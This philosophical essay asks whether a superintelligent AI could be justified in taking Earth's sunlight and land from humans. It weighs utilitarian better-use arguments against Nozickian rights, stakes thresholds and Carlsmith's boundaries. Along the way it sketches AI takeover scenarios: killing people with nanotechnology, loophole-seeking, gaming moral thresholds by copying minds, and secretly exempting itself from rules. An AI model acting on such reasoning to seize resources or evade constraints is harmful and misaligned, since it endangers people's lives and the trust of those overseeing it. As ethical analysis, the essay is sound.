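A total utilitarian counts the number of good lives added, so 4.5 × 10¹⁵ of them are worth just as much in a universe that already has 10²⁵ as in an empty one. If digital lives are as good as human ones, and nothing else is at stake, taking Earth's sunlight creates far more welfare than it destroys. Even the 800 billion watts that keep humans alive would create more welfare running digital minds, since they could run about 20 billion, or between two and three for each person.

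The share matters to someone who thinks each additional life adds less value as the population grows. Suppose the value of a population is the natural logarithm of its size. Increasing a population from eight billion to 4.5 × 10¹⁵, a factor of 560,000, then raises its value by about 13. Adding 4.5 × 10¹⁵ minds to a population of 10²⁵ raises its value by less than a billionth. Someone who also values variety, as Bostrom allows, would value a planet of humans more than a tiny increase in a kind of life that already fills the solar system.

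The share of resources needed to leave Earth to humans also matters in a bargain, because each side wants to know how much of its preferred outcome it can get. In one example, Shulman and Bostrom set aside 0.01% for humans, which would easily cover the sunlight that reaches Earth.

But it is risky to argue that humans should keep Earth because they would use only a tiny share of the sunlight, since the same reasoning could imply that humanity is too small a share of the population to matter. Eight billion humans would be less than one part in 10¹⁵ of a population of 10²⁵, so their share of the minds would be far smaller than their share of the sunlight. Häggström had a similar worry about Bostrom's argument for setting aside the Milky Way.

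A better approach is to compare what each individual would lose. Suppose the 10²⁵ minds already exist and could spare Earth by all running very slightly slower. Each would lose about 1.4 seconds of experience per century, while each person on Earth would otherwise lose the rest of their life. Someone who compares these losses one individual at a time will side with the humans, however many minds there are. A total utilitarian who accepts the same share and the same number of minds will add up all the lost seconds and side with the minds.

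The answer changes if some digital minds already depend on the light that would go to Earth, because switching them off would end their lives too. It then matters who was using the light first, and whether the builders should have created minds that could survive only by taking it.

### Whether a large universe makes taking Earth pointless

Space is so large that an AI that wanted only a limited amount, such as a few asteroids, would have no reason to bother humans. But Yudkowsky points out that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, its developer would call it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also create an ambitious one to do its work. If there are many AIs, humans could lose Earth to whichever one wants the most, unless the others stop it.

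Earth's small size also helps protect humans if taking the planet is risky. Barnett argued in a reply to Yudkowsky's essay that killing people would not be worthwhile for an AI just because it was easy, since the AI might gain even less than it lost. The United States could easily invade Costa Rica but would gain little by it. An AI that attacked people might meet resistance, and other AIs might stop trusting it. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anyone could resist, so the attacker would lose almost nothing. Barnett expects defences to improve before then. If he is right, humans are safe as long as they or their allies can make an attacker lose more than it would gain by taking Earth.

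Neither reason would stop a patient maximiser that expected to win easily, because Earth's sunlight would always be worth something to it.

The claim is weakest early on. The chemist Ugo Bardi argues in *The Limits to AIs* that humans and AIs are already competing for land, but that AIs will find better energy in space and may leave most of Earth to us. He compares the future boundary between humans and AIs to the treeline between forest and grass. He may be right about where the competition ends, but people would have to survive it first. Farms occupy about a third of the world's land, which is far more than one part in 2.2 billion of what an AI confined to Earth can reach.

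Under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to turn Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors, Earth would receive more sunlight than the entire swarm for the first third of the project. Earth receives as much sunlight as about 19 million square kilometres of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The swarm would start with one square kilometre and grow about 700-fold every five years, reaching only about half a million square kilometres after ten years. Faster growth would shorten the period in which Earth receives more light, but it would also make each day gained more valuable to an AI in a race.

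During these years, people would also have more power to refuse. A new AI might still depend on human-run power stations and chip factories, so attacking their owners could set it back by much more than a month. That is a reason to settle the terms before the AI can manage without human help.

Rivalry is harder to deal with because, as Christiano observes, a few days' head start can greatly change who gets the resources, even though it barely changes how much there is for everyone. But if every rival agreed to wait the same month and kept to the agreement, none would gain on the others, and together they would lose about a quarter of one galaxy.

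## Rights as limits on taking from existing people

An AI with no rivals would still give up something by sparing Earth, because the planet's sunlight could run about half a million digital minds for each living person. Someone who thinks the AI should spare Earth anyway needs a reason that does not depend on how much good other uses of the sunlight could do. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave one at the start of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he wrote that individuals have rights and that there are things nobody may do to them.

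### Constraints and goals

Nozick treats rights as side constraints on what each agent may do, not as a goal to promote by whatever means work best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives an example in which W is about to kill three people, and A can stop W only by killing an innocent person, B. If A's goal were to minimise killings, A should kill B. A side constraint forbids A from killing B, even though W will then violate the same constraint three times.

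An AI that aims to minimise theft might seize one country's farms to prevent a war in which armies would seize two countries' farms. An AI under a side constraint against theft would have to find another way to stop the war, so the farmers would be safe from that AI but could still lose their farms to the armies.

### The utility monster

Nozick imagined a utility monster that gains far more from each sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarianism seems to imply that everyone should be sacrificed to it. Suppose a family gets 100 units of well-being from its land, and an AI would get 100 million. If nothing else is at stake, a utilitarian should favour transferring the land to the AI.

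Nozick objects that this ignores the separateness of persons. A person can sensibly put up with a painful filling to avoid worse toothache later, because the one who suffers also benefits. Society is not a person who can accept a loss for its own later benefit. He writes that "there are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." If the AI takes the land, the family loses its home and gets nothing in return.

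As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a utilitarian does not have to believe that society is a person. They can start from the principle that it is rational to reduce harm, whoever suffers it, and treat getting a filling to avoid worse pain later as a special case that involves only one person. Nozick therefore needs to show that a benefit can outweigh a harm only when both fall within the same life.

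Even if he is right about that, it may show only that the family has no duty to give up its land, not that the AI would wrong the family by taking it. If taking the land would not wrong the family, the family could fight to keep it and the AI could fight to get it without either doing anything wrong. Nozick's answer is that taking the land fails to respect people who have only one life and their own plans for it. The encyclopedia describes this answer as suggestive but not compelling. But the utilitarian principle also needs a defence, so the gap in Nozick's argument is no reason to prefer that principle.

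### Whether the AI could take the land and pay for it

The AI could easily compensate the family, since 1% of its gain would be a million units, 10,000 times what the family lost. Whether it may take the land and pay afterwards depends on the kind of right the family has. A property rule forbids anyone from taking the land without the owner's consent, while a liability rule allows it as long as the taker makes up the owner's loss.

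Nozick is inconsistent about whether people may cross one another's boundaries without consent. In one chapter he lets them cross some boundaries if they pay compensation, but elsewhere he says that owning something means having the right to decide what happens to it. Both rules forbid killing, the first because nobody can compensate the dead.

For everything else, a liability rule would be weak protection against a very capable AI. The rule protects people only from ending up worse off, so the AI could move everyone into comfortable simulations against their will if they would be happier there. Only a right that protects people's choices would let them refuse, and a family with such a right could turn down any price, however high.

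### What the constraints cover

The constraint against killing and injuring people is the strongest, and Nozick expects readers to accept it more readily than the others. It does not depend on who owns what, so an AI could not get around it by buying all the land.

The things people need to live are harder to classify because people do not own some of the most important ones, such as sunlight. An AI that blocked Earth's sunlight with a Dyson swarm could claim that it had attacked nobody and stolen nothing, and that it foresaw the famine but did not intend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* warns about "avoision", or exploiting distinctions of this kind to do what morality would otherwise forbid. To protect people from an AI that is good at finding loopholes, the constraint has to prohibit cutting off what they need to live, whether or not the AI intends their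 deaths.

Nozick's version of Locke's condition on taking unclaimed things gives some further protection. People can object to an acquisition if it leaves them worse off overall than if the thing had stayed free for everyone to use. Blocking the sunlight would clearly leave them worse off. But Nozick thinks the taker can meet the condition by compensating them, so the AI might be allowed to replace the sunlight with lamps and free food. A right to subsistence that people can rely on would also have to forbid the AI from turning off the lamps later.

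People have a weaker claim to their present property than to life or subsistence. Nozick argues that people are entitled to what they hold if they got it through fair acquisition, fair transfer or redress for an earlier theft. He admits that almost all holdings have a history that includes conquest, slavery and fraud. This may mean that some landowners owe a great deal to the descendants of people whose land their ancestors took. It gives no claim to an AI that has never lost any land, because the landowners would owe the victims or their descendants, not whoever could farm the land best.

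Humans have no comparable claim to unowned space. Nozick never says exactly how people come to own things, but wanting something or looking at it through a telescope is surely not enough. He doubts that someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea would then own the sea. By the same reasoning, an AI would not own a galaxy just because a 30-gram probe had landed there. If AIs settled the galaxy anyway, humans on Earth would be no worse off than if it had stayed empty, so under Nozick's condition they would have no complaint.

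A strong right to life and subsistence therefore protects people's bodies, their food, and enough of the Earth and its sunlight to live on, but it does not entitle humanity to 20 billion galaxies. People may still want a share of those galaxies, and may have good reasons to compete for one, but an AI that got there first would not be stealing from them.

### Carlsmith on other people's backyards

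In his essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly separates two fears about an AI like Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips. One is that it would kill people and steal their belongings, and the other is that its values would shape the future.

He imagines a group of humans who love making paperclips. They are kind, law-abiding and very productive. Their honest trade makes everyone richer, and they gradually come to own most of the world's capital. In the end they turn most of the galaxies into paperclips, but everyone else keeps a secure home and far more resources than people have now.

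Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but not the same kind of wrong as murder or theft. He compares it to losing a race with another country to settle empty territory, which does not justify a violent response in the way that being invaded does.

The example also works with the roles reversed. To an AI that could fill a golf course with blissful minds, golfers might seem as wasteful as people who hoard paperclips. Carlsmith calls preferences about what others do with things that are properly theirs "meddling preferences." He observes that many theories of value are meddling because they rank whole worlds, including what people do with their own things. A better-use argument is also meddling when applied to an occupied golf course, but not when applied to an empty galaxy, which belongs to nobody.

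Respect for boundaries has limits. Carlsmith says that people may not torture children in their own homes, or digital minds on their own computers. But he thinks a person who woke up among peaceful aliens who spent all their resources on paperclips should mostly leave them alone, even though the aliens could use those resources to have fun. In a later essay in the same series, he counts pluralism and tolerance among our own values, so someone who leaves the aliens alone is acting on their own values, even if they see no value in paperclips.

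Carlsmith admits that it is often unclear when something becomes someone's, and asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory. Humans have taken a lot of that territory, so they need to explain why AIs should treat them better than they have treated animals. They could appeal to abilities that Nozick mentions, such as planning one's life as a whole and agreeing to mutual limits on behaviour. Anyone who relies on these abilities must accept that AIs that have them would have rights too. This is a serious problem only for people who want to own the AIs as well as keep their homes.

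### When enough is at stake

Many people who accept side constraints think emergencies can override them. The usual example is a hidden nuclear bomb that will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person to find it. Philosophers who think torture becomes permissible once enough lives depend on it are called threshold deontologists. Nozick leaves open whether rights hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

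His argument may also support less than he claims. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that his discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons might show that the family's claim outweighs a gain somewhat larger than its loss, but not that it outweighs every possible gain.

This is the hardest objection to using rights against a better-use argument, because astronomical numbers exceed any finite threshold. Suppose that killing one person is permissible only for the sake of a million other lives. Killing all eight billion people would then require a benefit of

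8 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 8 × 10¹⁵ lives.

Earth's sunlight could power 4.5 × 10¹⁵ minds at a time, so if each lived for a century, the second generation would bring the total past the threshold. Raising the threshold to a trillion lives per person would not protect existing people for long. It would then take 8 × 10²¹ lives to justify killing everyone, but on Bostrom's figures, settling the supercluster one second sooner adds 10²⁹ lives.

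In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen examines a general version of this idea, which he calls the Stakes Principle. It holds that when the stakes are high, constraints and people's freedom to favour their own interests tend to become insignificant, so people ought to do whatever is best. A natural interpretation is that constraints and this freedom are weighed against the stakes, and high enough stakes always outweigh them.

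Greaves and MacAskill use a stakes argument to support giving priority to the far future. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* explains that their principle applies only where there are no serious side constraints. The principle might therefore require people to give a great deal to benefit the future without permitting anyone to take it from them. The essay adds that moderate deontologists allow high enough stakes to override even the most serious constraints, so they still need to answer arguments that appeal to astronomical numbers.

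### Whether uncreated minds have a complaint

One answer is that the bomb threatens people who already exist, while the 10²⁹ lives would be lived by minds that don't exist yet. Each of the million people would lose something by dying, but if an AI leaves Earth its sunlight, the minds it could have run there never exist, so none of them can complain. A threshold might therefore count only people who would otherwise be harmed, in which case no number of uncreated minds would reach it.

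This protects existing people well, but it requires giving uncreated happy lives no weight when they compete with a person's life. A heavy discount would not be enough, because even if creating a good life mattered only a billionth as much as saving one, the lives never created because of a one-second delay would still count for as much as 10²⁰ deaths.

It is difficult to give no weight to people who might be created, because most people think it would be wrong to create someone whose life was nothing but agony. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out that we can refuse to create such a person for that person's own sake, even though nobody of that description will then ever exist. If a miserable life can give us this kind of reason not to create someone, then according to the essay, a happy life could in principle give us the same kind of reason to create someone. Those who give no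 weight to possible happy people have to insist that the two cases are different.

Defenders of existing people's rights could say that a miserable person has a complaint about being created, but nobody has a complaint when a happy person is not created. This view is reasonable, but it shares the problems that person-affecting theories have with climate policy. It also no longer applies once the digital minds exist, so an AI might create them first and then demand the resources to support them.

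### Whether small or merely possible benefits add up

Another answer accepts that future minds have claims but denies that many small claims can add up to outweigh a life. In a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which Mogensen discusses, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should rescue him no matter how many viewers would miss the match.

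One could explain this by saying that no amount of missed football is as bad as Jones's pain, but Mogensen describes an argument against that explanation. It is surely worse for a great many people to suffer pain slightly milder than Jones's than for him alone to suffer, and worse again for still more people to suffer still milder pain. If we keep going, we reach an enormous number of disappointed viewers, whose disappointment must be worse than Jones's pain.

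Mogensen thinks we can accept this conclusion and still say that we ought to rescue Jones. The argument works because "better than" carries over from step to step, but "ought to be chosen over" may not. He gives a sequence of cases involving a runaway train:

- You ought to divert the train so that it kills one person, rather than let it kill five.
- You ought to let it kill the five, rather than stop it by pushing someone in front of it who will survive with a life barely worth living.
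- Yet if the person you could push is the same one the diverted train would kill, you should not choose diverting over pushing, since pushing is better for that person and worse for nobody.

So the larger total may be better even though nobody ought to bring it about at Jones's expense. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls this combination strange, because it seems to mean that you ought to do something while hoping that you fail. Someone who respects Earth's boundaries but believes that a universe without humans would be better may likewise have to hope that an AI seizes the planet. They can avoid this if they also care how an outcome comes about, and so prefer a future with less total well-being to one that begins with a massacre.

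Tiny chances of large benefits raise a similar question. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI safety research for a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation.

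Curran argues that if small claims do not add up against much larger ones, Arthur should treat the patients. Each patient loses nearly everything without treatment, while each of the 100 million loses only a one-in-two-million chance of survival. We would think it wrong to let a child choke to avoid the tiny risk of dying while crossing the road to help, which suggests that such risks are too small to count against saving a life. Arthur also cannot tell the patients that he expects to save 50 other people, because either the catastrophe happens and 100 million people die or, almost certainly, it doesn't and nobody does.

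Under contractualism, a moral theory built around what people can justify to one another, an AI would have a weak case for taking a family's farm to make each of a trillion future minds slightly happier or slightly more likely to exist. But the theory also counts against paying for tiny reductions in the risk of human extinction, which is awkward for people who worry about AI. Curran concludes in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

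The view also doesn't protect existing people when each new mind would get a large benefit. Many philosophers who deny that any number of headaches can outweigh a death still think it is right to save ten people from paralysis before saving one person from death, because paralysis is serious enough to be weighed against death. If so, a whole digital life can surely be weighed against a human one. An AI that was almost certain it could give half a million minds a century of life each would be offering large and likely benefits. To reject its case for killing people, one needs to say that minds that are never created have no complaint, or that killing is wrong even when the total claims in favor of it are stronger.

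Under a stricter theory, we never add claims together and instead help whoever has the strongest claim. Half a million whole lives would then not outweigh one. But we would also have to save one person from death rather than any number from paralysis, and the theory does not easily explain why we should save five drowning people instead of one.

### Whether some constraints have no threshold

The most direct answer is that no amount of good can justify killing an innocent person. On this view, killing people to free resources for AI successors would be wrong however much good the successors did with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology calls this position absolutist and quotes Kant's remark, "Better the whole people should perish" than that injustice be done.

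But an absolutist must also refuse to kill one person to save everyone else on Earth, including that person's own children. The view also has trouble with risk, because almost any large project, from building a bridge to launching a probe, has some chance of killing a bystander. If even the smallest chance violated the constraint, almost no large project would be allowed. Allowing chances below one in a billion makes the view more practical, but then the absolutist has to defend a threshold after all.

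An absolute constraint on taking property is much less plausible than one on killing. Few people would let an asteroid destroy a city because a farmer refused to have a rocket in his field. One solution is a sliding scale, where more serious wrongs require more serious emergencies to justify them. An AI could then use the field to stop the asteroid, but could kill the farmer only if far more were at stake.

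It is hard to explain why killing an innocent person should become permissible when it would save 1,000 lives but not 900. A threshold can also be manipulated. If it is 1,000 and only 999 people are in danger, someone could endanger one more person to make the killing permissible and save all 1,000. An AI could do this far more easily than a human, because it could copy a mind in danger until the number reached the threshold.

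A better threshold for overriding rights would specify which benefits count, as well as how large they must be. For example, it might count only preventing deaths and other grave harms to people who already exist, excluding anyone deliberately endangered to meet the threshold. The asteroid and the nuclear bomb could then still justify overriding a right, but 10²⁹ possible lives could not. This position keeps most of absolutism's strength against better-use arguments without its worst implications. Its defender still has to explain why creating happy lives does not count, but need not accept that a farmer's right to a field must be respected even if the result is catastrophe.

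### Existing digital minds in need

None of this settles what people owe to digital minds that already exist. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such minds could have stronger claims than humans to government aid and natural resources, even if nobody violated a right.

In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell suggests that our sympathies may change if the monster starts out suffering terribly. Many people who would never give up land to make a blissful AI happier might think the family should give up some to end an AI's agony. Nozick's example may therefore be persuasive partly because his monster does not seem to need anything.

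Need can sometimes override property rights. If your child is having a severe allergic reaction, you may take an adrenaline injector from your neighbour's kitchen without waiting for permission. But this seems right only because a life is in danger, you have no other way to save it, and your neighbour can spare the injector. You should replace it afterwards. If your neighbour's child were having the same reaction, you could not take it.

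A digital mind about to lose power could have a similar claim to electricity from a family's spare solar panels. It would have no such claim to the field that feeds the family, since their need is just as urgent. The claim is also weaker if the mind has another way to survive. A starving person cannot wait a year for food, but it may be possible to save a digital mind to storage and restart it unharmed when there is more power. If so, few digital minds would need to take anything in an emergency, though it would still be wrong to leave them in storage for ever.

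Who should give up resources also depends on who is responsible for the need. Someone who created a million minds without any means of supporting them should give up their own resources before anyone else has to. If the creator has nothing left, the minds are still in need through no fault of their own, like a child whose parents gambled away the rent.

States spend far more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, and one could argue that humans may likewise help other humans first. Shulman and Bostrom reply that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppression. They add that if we owe more to our own community, this could favour digital minds who work alongside us over human strangers on the other side of the world.

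People might therefore have a duty to share. Whether a compulsory tax would dispossess them depends on what they were entitled to. Nozick thinks that taxing someone's earnings for redistribution makes other people part-owners of that person. Rawls replies that people earn their income under public rules and know in advance that some of it will go in tax. On this view, the tax takes nothing they had a right to keep. If the law already required landowners to support digital minds in need, a family that bought land under that law could not claim that the tax dispossessed them.

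But the rules would have to set a limit. Suppose the family must give up 10% of its remaining land each time a new group of digital minds is in need. After 22 levies, it would have less than a tenth of its original land. Each levy might seem modest, but together they would have much the same effect as seizing the farm. To share without being dispossessed, people need a guaranteed minimum that covers their food and homes, a ceiling on what they owe, and control over how fast new claimants come into existence.

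Carlsmith thinks digital minds may also deserve a say in how society develops. Yudkowsky proposed that programmers who could shape the whole future with an aligned AI should act on the considered wishes of all humanity, not just their own. His reasons include fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith argues that the same reasons apply to AIs with moral status who already share the world with us, even if we dislike their values. He doesn't think having a say would entitle these AIs to intrude on what belongs to others.

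### Whether the best rules would forbid seizure

Utilitarians can also defend rights by arguing that people fare better under rules that forbid seizure. Most people who want a neighbour's land can persuade themselves that they would use it better, and many are wrong. Secure property also spares everyone the effort and expense of guarding it. A utilitarian might therefore tell an AI to obey a rule against seizure even when it calculates that breaking the rule would do more good.

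In the example of the family's land, the AI's fallibility alone is not enough to justify the rule. Suppose the AI would gain its 100 million units only if it is right that it can feel anything, and would otherwise gain nothing. The family loses 100 units either way. Taking the land has a positive expected value as long as the AI's chance of being right is above

100 / 100,000,000 = one in a million.

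Fear is a much better reason. If eight billion people each lost one unit of well-being from worrying that they might be next, the total loss would be 80 times the AI's gain. But fear protects the family only if other people find out. An AI that could act in secret, or take everything before anyone had time to worry, would not cause this loss.

Carlsmith notes that the practical benefits of respecting boundaries often depend on the parties having roughly equal power. Two countries that could badly damage each other have good reason to respect their border, but a superintelligence might have nothing to fear from a village. He still warns against dismissing these benefits, because humans and AIs may be close enough in power for them to apply at crucial stages on the way to superintelligence. AIs with different values would then have a reason to support a fair arrangement that gave them a stake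 in the future.

The utilitarian case for a firm rule against seizing people's resources is strongest for the people who design the AI. At worst, an AI that spares humans might take a month longer to expand, and so lose about one part in 80 billion of the reachable galaxies. If permission to override people's rights raised the risk of the AI ruining the whole future by more than that fraction, the permission would do more harm than good, even for someone who cares only about total well-being. Nobody can currently show that an AI's judgement is anywhere near that safe, so a utilitarian designer should build in the rule.

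An existing AI that knew its judgement was almost perfect, however, would face a dilemma that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology describes for utilitarians who rely on rules. If the AI obeyed the rule when breaking it would clearly do more good, it would have no utilitarian reason for doing so. If it broke the rule whenever that did more good, the family would have no more protection than under ordinary utilitarianism. The AI could also tell everyone else to respect property while secretly exempting itself. This would be the most dangerous option for people, because they would not know they needed to defend themselves.

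The encyclopedia adds that such rules do not explain why the victim of a violation has a personal complaint. If the AI took the farm, a utilitarian could object that it had frightened the neighbours or set a bad example, but the family's complaint would be that the AI had taken their home.
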